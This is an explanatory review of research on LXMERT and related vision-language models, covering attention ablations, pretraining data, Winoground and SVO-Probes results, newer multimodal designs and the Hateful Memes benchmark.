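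Their main test was image retrieval on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. The model takes a caption and scores how well it matches each of 1,000 photographs. Recall at rank 1 is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph comes first, and guessing would score 0.1%. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model used the matching ability it had learned in pretraining and did no training on Flickr30k, so fine-tuning cannot account for the score.

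Hendricks and colleagues compared co-attention and merged attention with three more limited kinds:

- In language-query attention, only the words send queries across, so the words draw on the picture but the regions never draw on the sentence.
- In image-query attention, only the regions send queries across.
- In modality-specific attention, words attend only to words and regions only to regions. The two sides meet at the very end, where the model multiplies a summary of the sentence by a summary of the picture, number by number, and a small classifier judges the result.

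The table gives recall at rank 1 on Flickr30k. The one-directional models have 24 attention heads to make up for using only one of co-attention's two directions.

| Attention | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Co-attention | 41.9 | 59.1 |
| Merged | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Language-query | 33.6 | 52.5 |
| Image-query | 31.6 | 46.3 |
| Modality-specific | 16.9 | 15.4 |

Models did better when image and text could each attend to the other. The best one-directional model scored more than eight points below the co-attention model, and the model without any exchange scored 25 points below it, despite having as many parameters. A model with a single co-attention layer reached 37.2%, more than any one-directional model with its full set of layers. A model with five modality-specific layers before a single co-attention layer scored only 33.1%, so repeated exchange between the modalities seems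 to matter more than the number of layers.

The 16.9% score probably understates how well separate processing can work, because the training task suited it badly. The researchers also built a simple baseline that averages the region features and compares the result with a summary of the sentence. It learned by telling each true pair from 1,024 false ones. With the same data and no attention between the modalities, it scored 25.4%. This is still far below 41.9%, but the improvement suggests that a better training task can recover part of what a model loses without cross-attention.

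Retrieval tests only some of what a model needs to understand people. In the published examples, the co-attention model picked out details such as a lime green shirt. When it was wrong, it often chose a picture with much of the right content, such as a gathering of people who were not on a stage. But like the matching task in pretraining, retrieval seldom depends on who is doing what to whom. Winoground, a later test, was designed to require that distinction.

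### Which captions taught the most

Hendricks and colleagues also trained the base model on six different collections of pictures and text. Larger collections usually gave better results, with some exceptions. For example, training on COCO, which has 83,000 pictures, worked better than training on SBU, which has a million Flickr photographs with captions written by their owners.

One comparison kept the pictures fixed and changed only the text. Some COCO pictures have both ordinary captions and "narratives", which people gave while pointing at each part of the picture with a mouse. The model learned much more from the captions than from the narratives. To find out why, the researchers trained a language model on each collection's text and measured how well it predicted the captions in the retrieval test. Among the three collections with similar numbers of pictures, those with language closer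 to the test captions also led to better retrieval. COCO's captions ranked first on both measures, followed by Visual Genome's descriptions and then the narratives.

SBU gave poor results even though its captions resembled the test captions more closely than another set of narratives did, and it had twice as many pictures. Hendricks and colleagues blame noise, meaning captions that don't describe the picture. They measured the share of a caption's words that matched the object detector's labels for the picture, which averaged 14% for SBU and 25% for the narratives. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is weak evidence for it, because Conceptual Captions averaged only 11% and was still one of the two best collections for pretraining. Its greater size may have compensated for the noise, or the measure may miss captions that describe a picture well in words the detector doesn't know,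 such as the verb "comforting".

The best pretraining collection also depended on the test. Pretraining on COCO gave a score 3.8 points higher than the larger set of narratives did in zero-shot retrieval on Flickr30k, but 2.9 points lower after fine-tuning. On VQA, which has a large training set of its own, the choice of pretraining data made less difference.

### Did the models need to predict hidden regions?

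In LXMERT's ablations, removing the two region tasks reduced the NLVR2 score to the level of guessing. Hendricks and colleagues saw no such drop when they removed the task of predicting what a hidden region shows. Their model scored 41.1% on Flickr30k without the task, compared with 41.9% for the full version, and it did slightly better than the full version on COCO. They first had to retune the training, mainly by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The new settings made almost no difference to the full model. Removing the hidden-word task instead cut the Flickr30k score to 20.2%.

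Differences between the tests could explain part of the disagreement. Retrieval requires the same judgement that the matching task teaches, while NLVR2 requires counting and comparing across two photographs, for which a model might need better embeddings of individual objects. The training data also differed. DeepMind trained its model on 2.7 million different pictures with one caption each, while LXMERT was trained on far fewer pictures with dozens of sentences each, so LXMERT may have had more opportunity to rely on wording.

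UNITER's ablations count against both explanations, because they include NLVR2 and used captions from COCO and Visual Genome, the main sources of LXMERT's captions.

| UNITER's pretraining tasks | NLVR2 score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 51.0 |
| Hidden region features only | 52.2 |
| Hidden words only | 74.8 |
| Hidden words and matching | 76.0 |
| Hidden words, matching and two region tasks | 76.9 |

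Here the region tasks added about one point, and predicting region features was almost useless by itself. VisualBERT also reached 67.4% on NLVR2's development set without any region task. Tuning is the most likely explanation for LXMERT's result. Its NLVR2 scores followed an all-or-nothing pattern, so the version without region tasks may have failed to train under settings chosen for the full model. The initial weights may also have mattered, since UNITER and VisualBERT started with BERT's weights and LXMERT with random ones. But DeepMind's model also started with random weights, and it still worked without the region task.

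In two of the models most similar to LXMERT, most of the benefit of pretraining came from predicting words with the image available. This makes it less likely that LXMERT's own pretraining worked mainly by teaching it what objects look like and which labels the detector gives them. That is slightly more promising for social understanding, because captions mention actions and the detector's labels do not.

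### How much of the difference between models was architecture?

Bugliarello and colleagues trained ViLBERT, LXMERT, VisualBERT, UNITER and VL-BERT with the same code, the same 2.7 million web captions and the same three pretraining tasks. Most of the published differences in performance shrank. On NLVR2, VisualBERT trailed UNITER by almost 11 points in the original papers, but by only 1.6 points (71.3% to 72.9%) when trained the same way.

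LXMERT came last on both VQA (67.1%) and NLVR2 (69.1%), but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Every model made ten passes through the data, half as many as in LXMERT's original training, and LXMERT appears to learn more slowly than the others. The comparison also left out LXMERT's question-answering task and the millions of questions that went with it. The researchers then repeated the pretraining ten times for each model with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples. LXMERT's first run was its worst, scoring ten points below its average on one retrieval task.

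The other models' scores also varied by chance. On several tasks they differed by more than a point between pretraining runs, and repeating only the fine-tuning often produced a gap of a point or more between the best and worst results. DeepMind's table lists one score for each kind of attention, so co-attention's 1.9-point advantage over merged attention could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gaps of eight and 25 points.

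Bugliarello and colleagues used the repeated runs to test whether having one stream or two made a difference. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference on only one of five measures, choosing the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph. ViLBERT was the only two-stream model in this test, because LXMERT had not finished learning. How a model first embeds its inputs often mattered more than the number of streams. In this set-up, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER differed only in their embedding layers. VisualBERT, which gets no information about where each image region is, scored 69.7% at finding the object that a phrase refers to, while UNITER scored 71.9%.

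The study also tested the models on a contrast set for NLVR2, a version of the test with small changes that reverse the right answers. LXMERT scored about 15 points lower on it than on the standard test. Models that had been well ahead of LXMERT on the standard test scored about the same as LXMERT on the contrast set, which suggests that part of their lead came from patterns in the standard test's examples.

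The two studies suggest that LXMERT's cross-attention is a good way to let words and image regions exchange information, but that merged attention works about equally well. The social tests of ViLBERT, VisualBERT and UNITER should therefore be a fair guide to what LXMERT could do, provided the models had comparable training data.

### What became of cross-attention

Cross-attention models are slow at searching large collections. To rank 1,000 photographs for 5,000 captions, a model like LXMERT has to process five million pairs. A model with separate encoders processes each picture and each caption once, 6,000 inputs in all, and then only compares the results. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) took this second route. It has one encoder for pictures and another for text, with no attention between them, and it learns through a contrastive loss. In the general form that Hendricks and colleagues give, the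 loss for one true pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+\sum_{n}e^{s_n}}$$

where s is the score of the true pair and each s_n is the score of a false one. The fraction is a softmax, so the model lowers its loss by scoring the true pair above all the false ones. Separate encoders make this cheap, because every caption in a training batch can serve as a false match for every other picture. Hendricks and colleagues found that the contrastive loss helped their models without cross-attention and made no improvement to a small model with it.

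CLIP cannot write an answer to a question, but its image encoder became a standard component of models that can. Such an encoder typically turns an image into several hundred embeddings, called image tokens, each representing a small patch. This removes the need for an object detector with a fixed list of classes. Two designs for connecting the image tokens to a large language model became common.

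DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps cross-attention, adding it between the self-attention and feed-forward layers of a language model, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) traces this pattern back to ViLBERT and LXMERT. But Flamingo uses only one of LXMERT's two directions, so the text representations draw on the image and not the reverse. That arrangement scored eight points lower than co-attention in DeepMind's earlier experiment, but it lets developers leave most of an expensive language model unchanged.

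LLaVA (2023) uses a form of merged attention. A small network converts the image tokens into the format of word embeddings, and the language model processes them as if they were part of the text. Unlike VisualBERT and UNITER, LLaVA uses a language model that writes from left to right, so each token can attend only to the tokens before it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ViCA* that when the picture comes first, the image tokens cannot attend to the question. The region showing a carrot could draw on the word "eating" in LXMERT, whereas LLaVA has to relate the picture to the question through the embeddings of the words.

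LLaVA's design, which feeds image tokens into the language model, became the usual one. According to *D-Attn* (2025), Flamingo, Idefics and Llama 3 are among the exceptions that use cross-attention, but Idefics' developers switched to LLaVA's design for their second version because it performed better. Its advantage may depend on whether the language model is trained further. In a small captioning experiment with a frozen language model, *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports better results for cross-attention than for a LLaVA-style connection.

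### Recent comparisons of accuracy and cost

In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained both designs from the same language model on the same data. Cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average, with most of the loss on charts and infographics. But in a simulated captioning task on continuous video, it processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for the other design, and used about a fifth of the memory.

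Two other groups modified existing LLaVA-type models to reduce the attention between text and images. In *VISion On Request*, Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues (2026) divided their tests into coarse ones, such as GQA, and ones needing fine detail, such as reading scanned documents. Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that the image tokens stayed unchanged inside the language model and the text tokens could attend to them in only eight of its 32 layers. The table compares the usual design with versions that rely on cross-attention alone.

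| Comparison | Image tokens in the text | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues, GQA | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Böhle and colleagues, charts | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| Bulat and colleagues, coarse tests | 61.5 | 63.4 |
| Bulat and colleagues, fine detail | 57.1 | 52.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, GQA | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, text in photographs | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The scores are close on general questions about a picture, but cross-attention does worse when small details matter. Bulat and colleagues attribute this to cross-attention reading the image tokens without refining them. They added seven layers in which the image tokens also attend to one another, which raised the fine-detail average from 52.0 to 58.3. Their final system, which adjusts the number of these layers for each question, needs 8.6 times less computation than the original model, not counting the image encoder. It also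 scores slightly higher, although its additional training may have contributed.

Liu and colleagues come closer to calling such refinement unnecessary. Their model kept 97.8% of the original's accuracy across nine tests with 4.1% of the computation spent on the picture, and processed its input 3.5 times faster. But they tested only single pictures and acknowledge that video may need more interaction between image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 also starts with only 576 image tokens, so it has less fine detail to lose than a high-resolution model.

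None of these comparisons includes a test of social understanding. Judging who is hugging whom may be like the coarse questions, where the design that needs less compute does almost as well. Working out where someone is looking depends on a few pixels around the eyes, so it may be more like reading a chart.

Video adds a further problem because social cues pass quickly. When Böhle and colleagues converted an existing video model to cross-attention, they let each word attend only to the latest frame. The model kept information about earlier frames in the text and in a marker after each frame, whose embedding acts as a short summary. The converted model scored only 3.9% lower on average on general video tests. But if a woman glances at her daughter before answering a question, the model can use that glance later only if the summary of that frame includes it.

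## Two tests of whether the model relates what it sees to what it reads

Researchers have used two main kinds of test to see whether models like LXMERT connect pictures with words. In the first, they remove the picture or the sentence and measure how much worse the model predicts the other. In the second, they show the model pairs of scenes that contain the same things in different roles. They have run both kinds on LXMERT, though in one case only on a retrained copy.

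### Taking away the picture or the sentence

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) reused two tasks from the models' pretraining, predicting hidden words and predicting what a hidden image region shows, so the models needed no extra training. The test data came from Flickr30k Entities, a version of Flickr30k in which people have linked phrases in the captions to boxes in the photographs. The part they used contains 1,000 photographs and 14,433 phrases with their boxes.

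For a caption that mentions a girl playing tennis, the researchers tested word prediction by hiding "girl" and giving the model the whole picture, the picture without the regions covering the girl, or no usable picture. They replaced the removed regions with average features, which stayed within the usual range of inputs but carried no information about the scene. To test region prediction, they hid the girl's region and everything that overlapped it. The model then had to predict the object's class with the full caption, the caption without the phrase for the girl, or every word hidden.

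For a hidden word, the error is $-\log_2 p$, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right word. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/4 costs two. For a hidden region, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q for the object classes are from the detector's probabilities p:

$$\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

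It is zero when the model and the detector agree exactly.

Frank and colleagues tested LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, in versions that Bugliarello and colleagues had retrained on web captions. Removing the picture increased the error in predicting words by up to 25%. Removing the text increased the error in predicting image regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing only the phrase for the object increased it by 0.5% to 3%. LXMERT's region predictions changed least and ViLBERT's changed most. The word and region errors are different measures, so their percentages are hard to compare, but removing all the text also made only a 4% difference in a UNITER model that the researchers trained with a more conventional classification error.

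The 25% probably overstates how much the picture contributes. As a control, Frank and colleagues trained BERT on the same web captions without pictures, which reduced its error from 7.44 to 5.39 bits. The five models did better than this control with the picture and worse without it. Part of their drop in performance therefore came from removing an input they had always had in training. Still, their advantage over the control when they had the picture shows that they had learned to use pictures to predict words.

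Removing only the girl's regions did much less harm than removing the whole picture. Some information about her remained in neighbouring regions that partly overlapped her box, and the loss grew when the researchers removed more of those regions. The rest of the scene may also help a model guess who is in it.

LXMERT's design may explain why it ignores the text. It passes image regions through five layers of their own before combining them with words, whereas ViLBERT sends them straight to the layers that exchange information between image and text. Frank and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's extra layers learn to identify a hidden object from its surroundings alone. LXMERT was the best of the five models at predicting regions, so ignoring the sentence did not hurt its performance on this task.

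These figures come from the retrained LXMERT, which was probably undertrained. The original LXMERT was trained on captions that described their pictures more faithfully than web text does, which may have made the words more useful for predicting image regions.

### Were the detector's labels to blame?

Frank and colleagues tried to find out why the models used the text so little. They changed the starting weights, trained some models on pictures first, and hid more or fewer of the overlapping regions. None of this made much difference. They then examined the detector's labels, which the models had learned to predict.

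This check used 10,159 cases in which the noun in the caption was also one of the detector's classes. The detector's top class matched the caption's noun in 38% of cases, and the noun was among its top ten classes in 75%. When the top class was a kind of person, it differed from the caption's noun more than half the time. In most of these errors the caption's noun was also a kind of person, and some of the differences must be trivial, such as "guy" for "man".

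The researchers suspect that training on such labels led the models to ignore the sentence. If a caption contains "girl" but the label is often "woman" or "person", the caption does little to help a model predict the label. Noisy labels could also have distorted the test itself, so Frank and colleagues scored the models again with the captions' nouns as the right answers. The models still made almost no use of the text, even though the answer was now a word in the sentence. This suggests that they learned to ignore the text during training, but the researchers did not train a model on clean labels to see whether that would change.

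For many tasks, the weakness matters less than it might seem. LXMERT answers questions from the marker at the start of the sentence, so it mainly needs information to pass from the picture to the text side, and the experiment shows that some does. But the hidden phrases named people and things, so a model could do well on them by linking "girl" to a girl, without representing what she is doing or to whom.

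### Telling one action from another

Verbs are harder than nouns for image-language transformers. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, built a test called SVO-Probes from more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs with 421 verbs. They started with subject-verb-object combinations that were common in the web captions used for pretraining, such as "girl, lie, grass". For each combination, they found a matching photograph and others that differed in one part, such as a girl sitting on grass. Human annotators confirmed that the sentence fitted the matching photograph but not the others.

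The main model in the experiment was the co-attention model from DeepMind's earlier comparison, which resembles ViLBERT and LXMERT. It had to classify each sentence as matching or not matching its photograph, using only what it had learned in pretraining. The scores are percentages, and a model that always gave the same answer would average 50%.

| Part that differs | Matching pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs rejected | Average |
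|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 94.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 |
| Subject | 94.4 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Verb | 93.8 | 27.8 | 60.8 |

The model accepted nearly everything, including most sentences with the wrong verb. Its pretraining is a likely cause. The matching task seldom used false sentences that were almost right, and many web captions fit their pictures only loosely. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh pretrained the same model on COCO's cleaner captions, it rejected 55.5% of the sentences with the wrong verb, but also more of the correct ones. LXMERT's original training included COCO, so it may have been less prone to accepting everything.

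Leaving out the hidden-region task also helped. The model then rejected 45.5% of the wrong verbs, and its average on verbs rose from 60.8% to 65.5%. This fits the suspicion that predicting the detector's labels does little to help the model connect pictures with language, and may even hinder it.

"Argue", "break" and "cut" were among the hardest verbs, while "tackle", "congratulate" and "celebrate" were among the easiest. One possible reason is that an argument often looks like any other conversation except for the faces and gestures, whereas a tackle or a celebration may come with a sports field or a crowd. But the researchers found no simple property that separated easy verbs from hard ones. The frequency of a combination in the pretraining captions did not explain why verbs were harder than nouns.

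Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, ran the test on a retrained LXMERT. It accepted 95.5% of the matching sentences but rejected only 18.8% of those with the wrong verb. The overall accuracy they report, 45.0%, is below the 50% expected from guessing because the test has about twice as many mismatched pairs as matching ones. Giving both kinds equal weight, as Hendricks and Nematzadeh did, would raise it to about 57%.

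Beňová and colleagues argue that matching is a poor test of how well a model handles verbs, because it relies on a single summary of the whole picture and sentence. They hid the verb in correct captions and checked whether it appeared among the model's top five predictions. It did about 74% of the time for LXMERT, ViLBERT, UNITER and VisualBERT. But removing the whole picture lowered the figure by only around 13%, so the rest of the caption was usually enough. Accepting any of five predictions also makes the test lenient. For a girl on grass, the list might include "sitting", "lying" and "standing", and the model would get credit whichever was right. The experiment shows that these models can predict verbs that suit a scene, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognize the action in the picture.

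### The same words in a different order

A model can recognise an action and still confuse the people involved. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests this with 400 examples, each made of two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, a taller person hugs a shorter one in the first photograph, and the shorter person hugs the taller one in the second. Four experts in language and vision wrote the captions and chose the photographs. They avoided gendered words by using phrases such as "the taller person" or "an older person".

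Word order matters especially in social scenes because people can easily exchange roles. A model that sees a person and a horse can guess that the person is the rider. With two people, either one could be hugging, pushing or comforting the other, and a moderator who confuses the roles may mistake a victim for an attacker. *VALSE* (2021), another test of image-language models, includes captions that swap the two participants, such as "A woman shouts at the man." A model can't detect the swap just by identifying the people and objects in the picture.

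Winoground has three scores. Write $s(C,I)$ for the model's score for caption C with image I, where caption 0 belongs to image 0 and caption 1 to image 1. The text score measures whether the model finds the right caption for each image. It gives a point for an example only if both of these hold:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

The image score measures whether it finds the right image for each caption:

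$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)$$

The group score gives a point only if the model earns both of the others. Suppose a model produces these scores for the two hugs:

| | Image 0 | Image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 0: the taller person hugs the shorter person | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Caption 1: the shorter person hugs the taller person | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, so the model gets the text point. But both captions score higher with image 0, perhaps because the hug is easier to see there. The model therefore picks the wrong image for caption 1 and gets neither the image point nor the group point.

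A model that assigns scores at random has a 1/2 chance of getting each comparison right. The text score and the image score each require two independent comparisons to be right, so the chance level for each is 1/4, or 25%. The group score requires both correct pairs to score higher than both incorrect pairs. Its four comparisons use the same four numbers, so they aren't independent and their probabilities can't be multiplied. Four different numbers have 24 equally likely orders. The correct pairs take the top two places in four of them, because there are two ways to order the correct pairs and two ways to order the incorrect ones. The chance level is therefore 4/24, or 16.67%.

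Thrush and colleagues tested LXMERT with its original training data, along with many other models. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| UNITER (large version) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| ViLBERT | 23.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
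| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

No model reached chance on the group score. A model that ranks the same image higher for both captions gets an image score of zero, while random guessing gets 25%. Scores below chance therefore don't mean that the models understood the captions and got them backwards. The results suggest that LXMERT often ranked the same image higher regardless of the caption, and that changing the word order had little effect on its rankings.

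LXMERT did worst on the examples most like the social case. Its group score was 6.38% when the captions differed by a swap of nouns, and 2.58% when the swap involved verbs, adjectives or other words describing how things are related. LXMERT got none of the examples right in a small set where both photographs came from the same series, usually with the same people and a similar background. People scored 91.3% on that set.

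Models with merged attention and models with separate streams both failed, so the type of attention doesn't explain the result. The amount of training data may matter more. Thrush and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the number of pretraining images and the text score, after leaving out CLIP and a similarly large model. LXMERT was pretrained on 180,000 images, among the fewest of these models. But the models also differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that more images would have helped.

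The human scores are conservative because workers judged each pair of image and caption without seeing the alternatives. At least ten online workers judged each pair, and the share who accepted it was its human score. In one example, a child looks at someone through a magnifying glass in one picture and only holds the glass in the other. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, which is reasonable for each picture by itself. People who saw the whole example would probably do better.

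### What else Winoground demands

Some examples are difficult for reasons unrelated to word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 and labelled those that needed other skills besides understanding word order, or instead of it. They labelled 38 because an important detail was small, blurred or hidden in the background, 56 because a picture was unusual, and 50 because a caption was awkward or hard to parse. In others, each caption could fit both pictures until someone saw the alternative. One example requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded and polar bears aren't, and another requires reading French. A few are too easy, because the shared words have unrelated meanings, as in "banana split". Only 171 examples had no label.

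A low score on the full test is therefore not a pure measure of failure to understand roles. But LXMERT, UNITER and CLIP also had low scores on the 171 examples without labels, which exclude the awkward ones, and LXMERT scored below chance in every category, including the easy one.

Diwan and colleagues also gave the models an easier task. They pooled all 800 images and 800 captions and checked whether the right image was among a model's ten best choices for each caption. A model only had to find the right kind of scene, without telling the two similar images apart. CLIP succeeded 81.3% of the time and LXMERT only 26.5%. For CLIP, the contrast between this result and its Winoground score suggests a specific difficulty with how the parts of a scene fit together. LXMERT often failed to recognise what the photograph was about, so its Winoground score is weak evidence about whether roles gave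 it additional trouble.

To locate the failure, the researchers paraphrased the captions, for example changing "A human viewing a cat on a screen" to "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". They took LXMERT's embeddings for the marker that summarises the sentence and tried to separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other with a simple boundary. They succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% when they grouped the paraphrases arbitrarily. LXMERT's text embeddings therefore reflect some of the difference between the two captions. The separation stopped improving and eventually declined after the layers where cross-attention begins.

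When Diwan and colleagues added the paraphrases to the test, LXMERT's group score rose only from 2.75% to 3.25%. A small network trained on 300 of the examples to choose the better match from LXMERT's final embeddings did about as well as chance on the other 100, choosing correctly between 48.5% and 54.5% of the time. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem probably lies in connecting text with image, more than in understanding the text. They did not run the same analysis on the image side, so the region features may instead have lacked the necessary details.

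### Has a model overtaken people?

Newer models do much better. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They asked the model whether an image showed what a caption described and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. Under the original scoring, its group score was 69.75%, more than seventeen times LXMERT's but below the human 85.5%. Under a new way of scoring, it reached 91.38%, which they present as the first result above human performance on Winoground.

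The new measure, called group matching, considers the two possible ways to pair the images with the captions and chooses the one with the higher total. The model gets a point if

$$s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)+s(C_1,I_0)$$

In the example of the two hugs, the correct pairing adds up to 0.90 + 0.62 = 1.52 and the incorrect one to 0.60 + 0.88 = 1.48, so the model passes here even though it failed on the original group score. Its general tendency to score image 0 higher no longer matters, because each pairing includes image 0 once.

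There are only two pairings, so a model with random scores is right 50% of the time, up from 16.67%. This higher chance level accounts for much of the improvement in weak models. SigLIP-B16, like CLIP, has separate encoders.

| | Original group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.67 | 50.00 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |
| People | 85.50 | not measured |

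One way to allow for the different chance levels is to rescale each score so that chance is 0% and all correct is 100%. GPT-4.1 then gets 64% on the original measure and 83% on the new one, while people get 83% on the original. SigLIP goes from below chance to 34%, so the new measure shows some ability that the original missed, though much less than the rise in its raw scores from 10% to 67% suggests.

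The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human 85.5% comes from the old measure. A point under the old rules requires both correct pairs to score higher than both incorrect ones, which also earns a point under the new rules. People would therefore score at least 85.5% under group matching, and probably higher. Their score could well exceed GPT-4.1's 91.38%, but nobody has reported it.

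Zhu and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds on the new measure can then succeed on the old one. Further training on the pairing it chose can make its individual scores agree with that choice. This method is valid, but it requires knowing in advance that each of the two images matches a different one of the two captions. In the original test, the model gets only one image and one caption at a time, as the workers did in their task.

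In the procedure that gives the paper its name, a model pairs the images and captions throughout the test, keeps the pairings in which the winning total leads by a wide margin, and trains on them as if they were correct. It then repeats this, gradually lowering the margin. The model uses no human labels, but it does train on the test's own images and captions. The procedure raised SigLIP-B16's score from 67.0% to 72.5%. GPT-4.1's result used the new way of scoring without this training.

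The better measure depends on the purpose. Group matching is a sensible way to test whether a model's scores contain any information about roles. But a care robot in use sees one scene, without a second photograph in which the people have changed places. It can compare several descriptions of that scene, which is closest to the text score, but it can't cancel out a general preference for one image over another.

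### Scores from 2026

Smaller models have also improved. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that compact models that process image and text together now consistently score above chance on Winoground, which many earlier models of that kind did not. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an openly available multimodal language model. It had a group score of 62.8% by the original rules, while LLaVA-1.5 had 27.5% and CLIP 9.0%. (The paper gives the chance level as 6.3%, which treats the text and image scores as independent. The correct figure is 16.67%.)

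Bhattacharya raised Qwen's score to 66.0% without further training. A program first extracted statements from the captions about who does what to whom. The model then selected the statements that fitted the picture and used them to make its final judgement. Giving LLaVA a list of such statements lowered its score from 27.5% to 20.3%, so the method seems to help only models that can already check the statements against the picture.

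All of these results are below the human 85.5%, including GPT-4.1's 69.75%, the highest under the original rules. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.1, so its score probably understates what current systems can do. The near-total failure of 2022 was not a permanent limit of models trained on images and text. The newer models differ from LXMERT in size, data and design, and these scores don't show which of those differences led to the improvement.

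Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in the captions while keeping the original answers. Qwen's group score fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, and CLIP's fell from 9.0% to 7.5%. For the two hugs, the swap turns each caption into the other, so a model that followed the roles perfectly would now get the example wrong. In many other examples, it produces an odd sentence or changes something else. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds, so we can't infer from the 43.0% how often Qwen ignored the roles. Qwen's larger drop suggests that it relied on the roles more than CLIP did, although the odd wording may account for part of the drop.

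## Hateful memes: LXMERT and its relatives applied to content moderation

LXMERT learned from sentences that describe a picture or ask about it, but a meme's caption usually makes a remark instead. Readers have to work out the point from the picture and what they know about the people or events involved. Judging memes is therefore a more social task than matching Winoground's captions to images, and one of the few social tasks on which researchers have fine-tuned LXMERT itself.

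Facebook launched the Hateful Memes Challenge, a $100,000 competition, in May 2020. More than 3,300 people took part, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020).

### Harmless twins for hateful memes

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) describe how they built the collection of 10,000 memes. They define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacking a terrorist group doesn't count, and mocking a celebrity counts only if the attack concerns one of these characteristics.

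The researchers began with over a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed memes containing slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. Annotators then rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and other annotators rated the results for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they looked for a "benign confounder", the smallest change to the picture or the text that would make the meme harmless.

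A photograph of a snail with the caption "Here comes our fastest runner" mildly insults the runner. If a cheetah replaces the snail, the same caption becomes a compliment. If the snail stays and the caption becomes "Snails like wet weather", the post insults nobody. A model needs both the picture and the text to identify the insult, because the compliment has the same text and the remark about the weather has the same picture.

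A model can use both the caption and the picture without understanding the joke. It could give one point each to the runner caption and the snail picture, and none to the weather caption or the cheetah picture. If it flags only memes with two points, it classifies all three correctly without connecting "fastest" with the slowness of snails. To do this on new memes, it would only need to have learned which captions and pictures often appear in insults.

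Even with this design, a text-only model could in principle classify 80% of the original test set correctly. In that set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and text, and 10% are hateful through one part alone, nearly always the text. Another 20% are harmless versions of hateful memes with a new picture, 20% are harmless versions with a new text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. A text-only model must give the same answer to a hateful meme and to its harmless version with a new picture, so it gets one of the two wrong. These errors make up 20% of the set, and the model could be right about the rest.

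The challenge tests social knowledge and implied meaning, such as which comparisons are degrading and which stereotype a caption relies on. It doesn't test understanding of behaviour over time, because a meme doesn't show people responding to each other or changing their minds. It also omits the author, the accompanying post and the replies. The labels record annotators' judgements of whether a meme fitted the definition. Agreement between annotators was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

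### LXMERT's score

The competition ranked entries by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) reports scores for LXMERT and several relatives on the validation memes. *Enhance Multimodal Model Performance with Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) does the same for models that include text-only and image-only baselines. The last column of the table gives Kiela and colleagues' published results on their own test set. The columns use different memes, so only scores in the same column are directly comparable.

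| Model | Zhong | Li, Zhang and Huang | Kiela and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | not tested | 0.554 | 0.577 |
| Text only | not tested | 0.614 | 0.690 |
| LXMERT | 0.688 | not tested | not tested |
| ViLBERT | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.745 |
| VisualBERT | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.754 |

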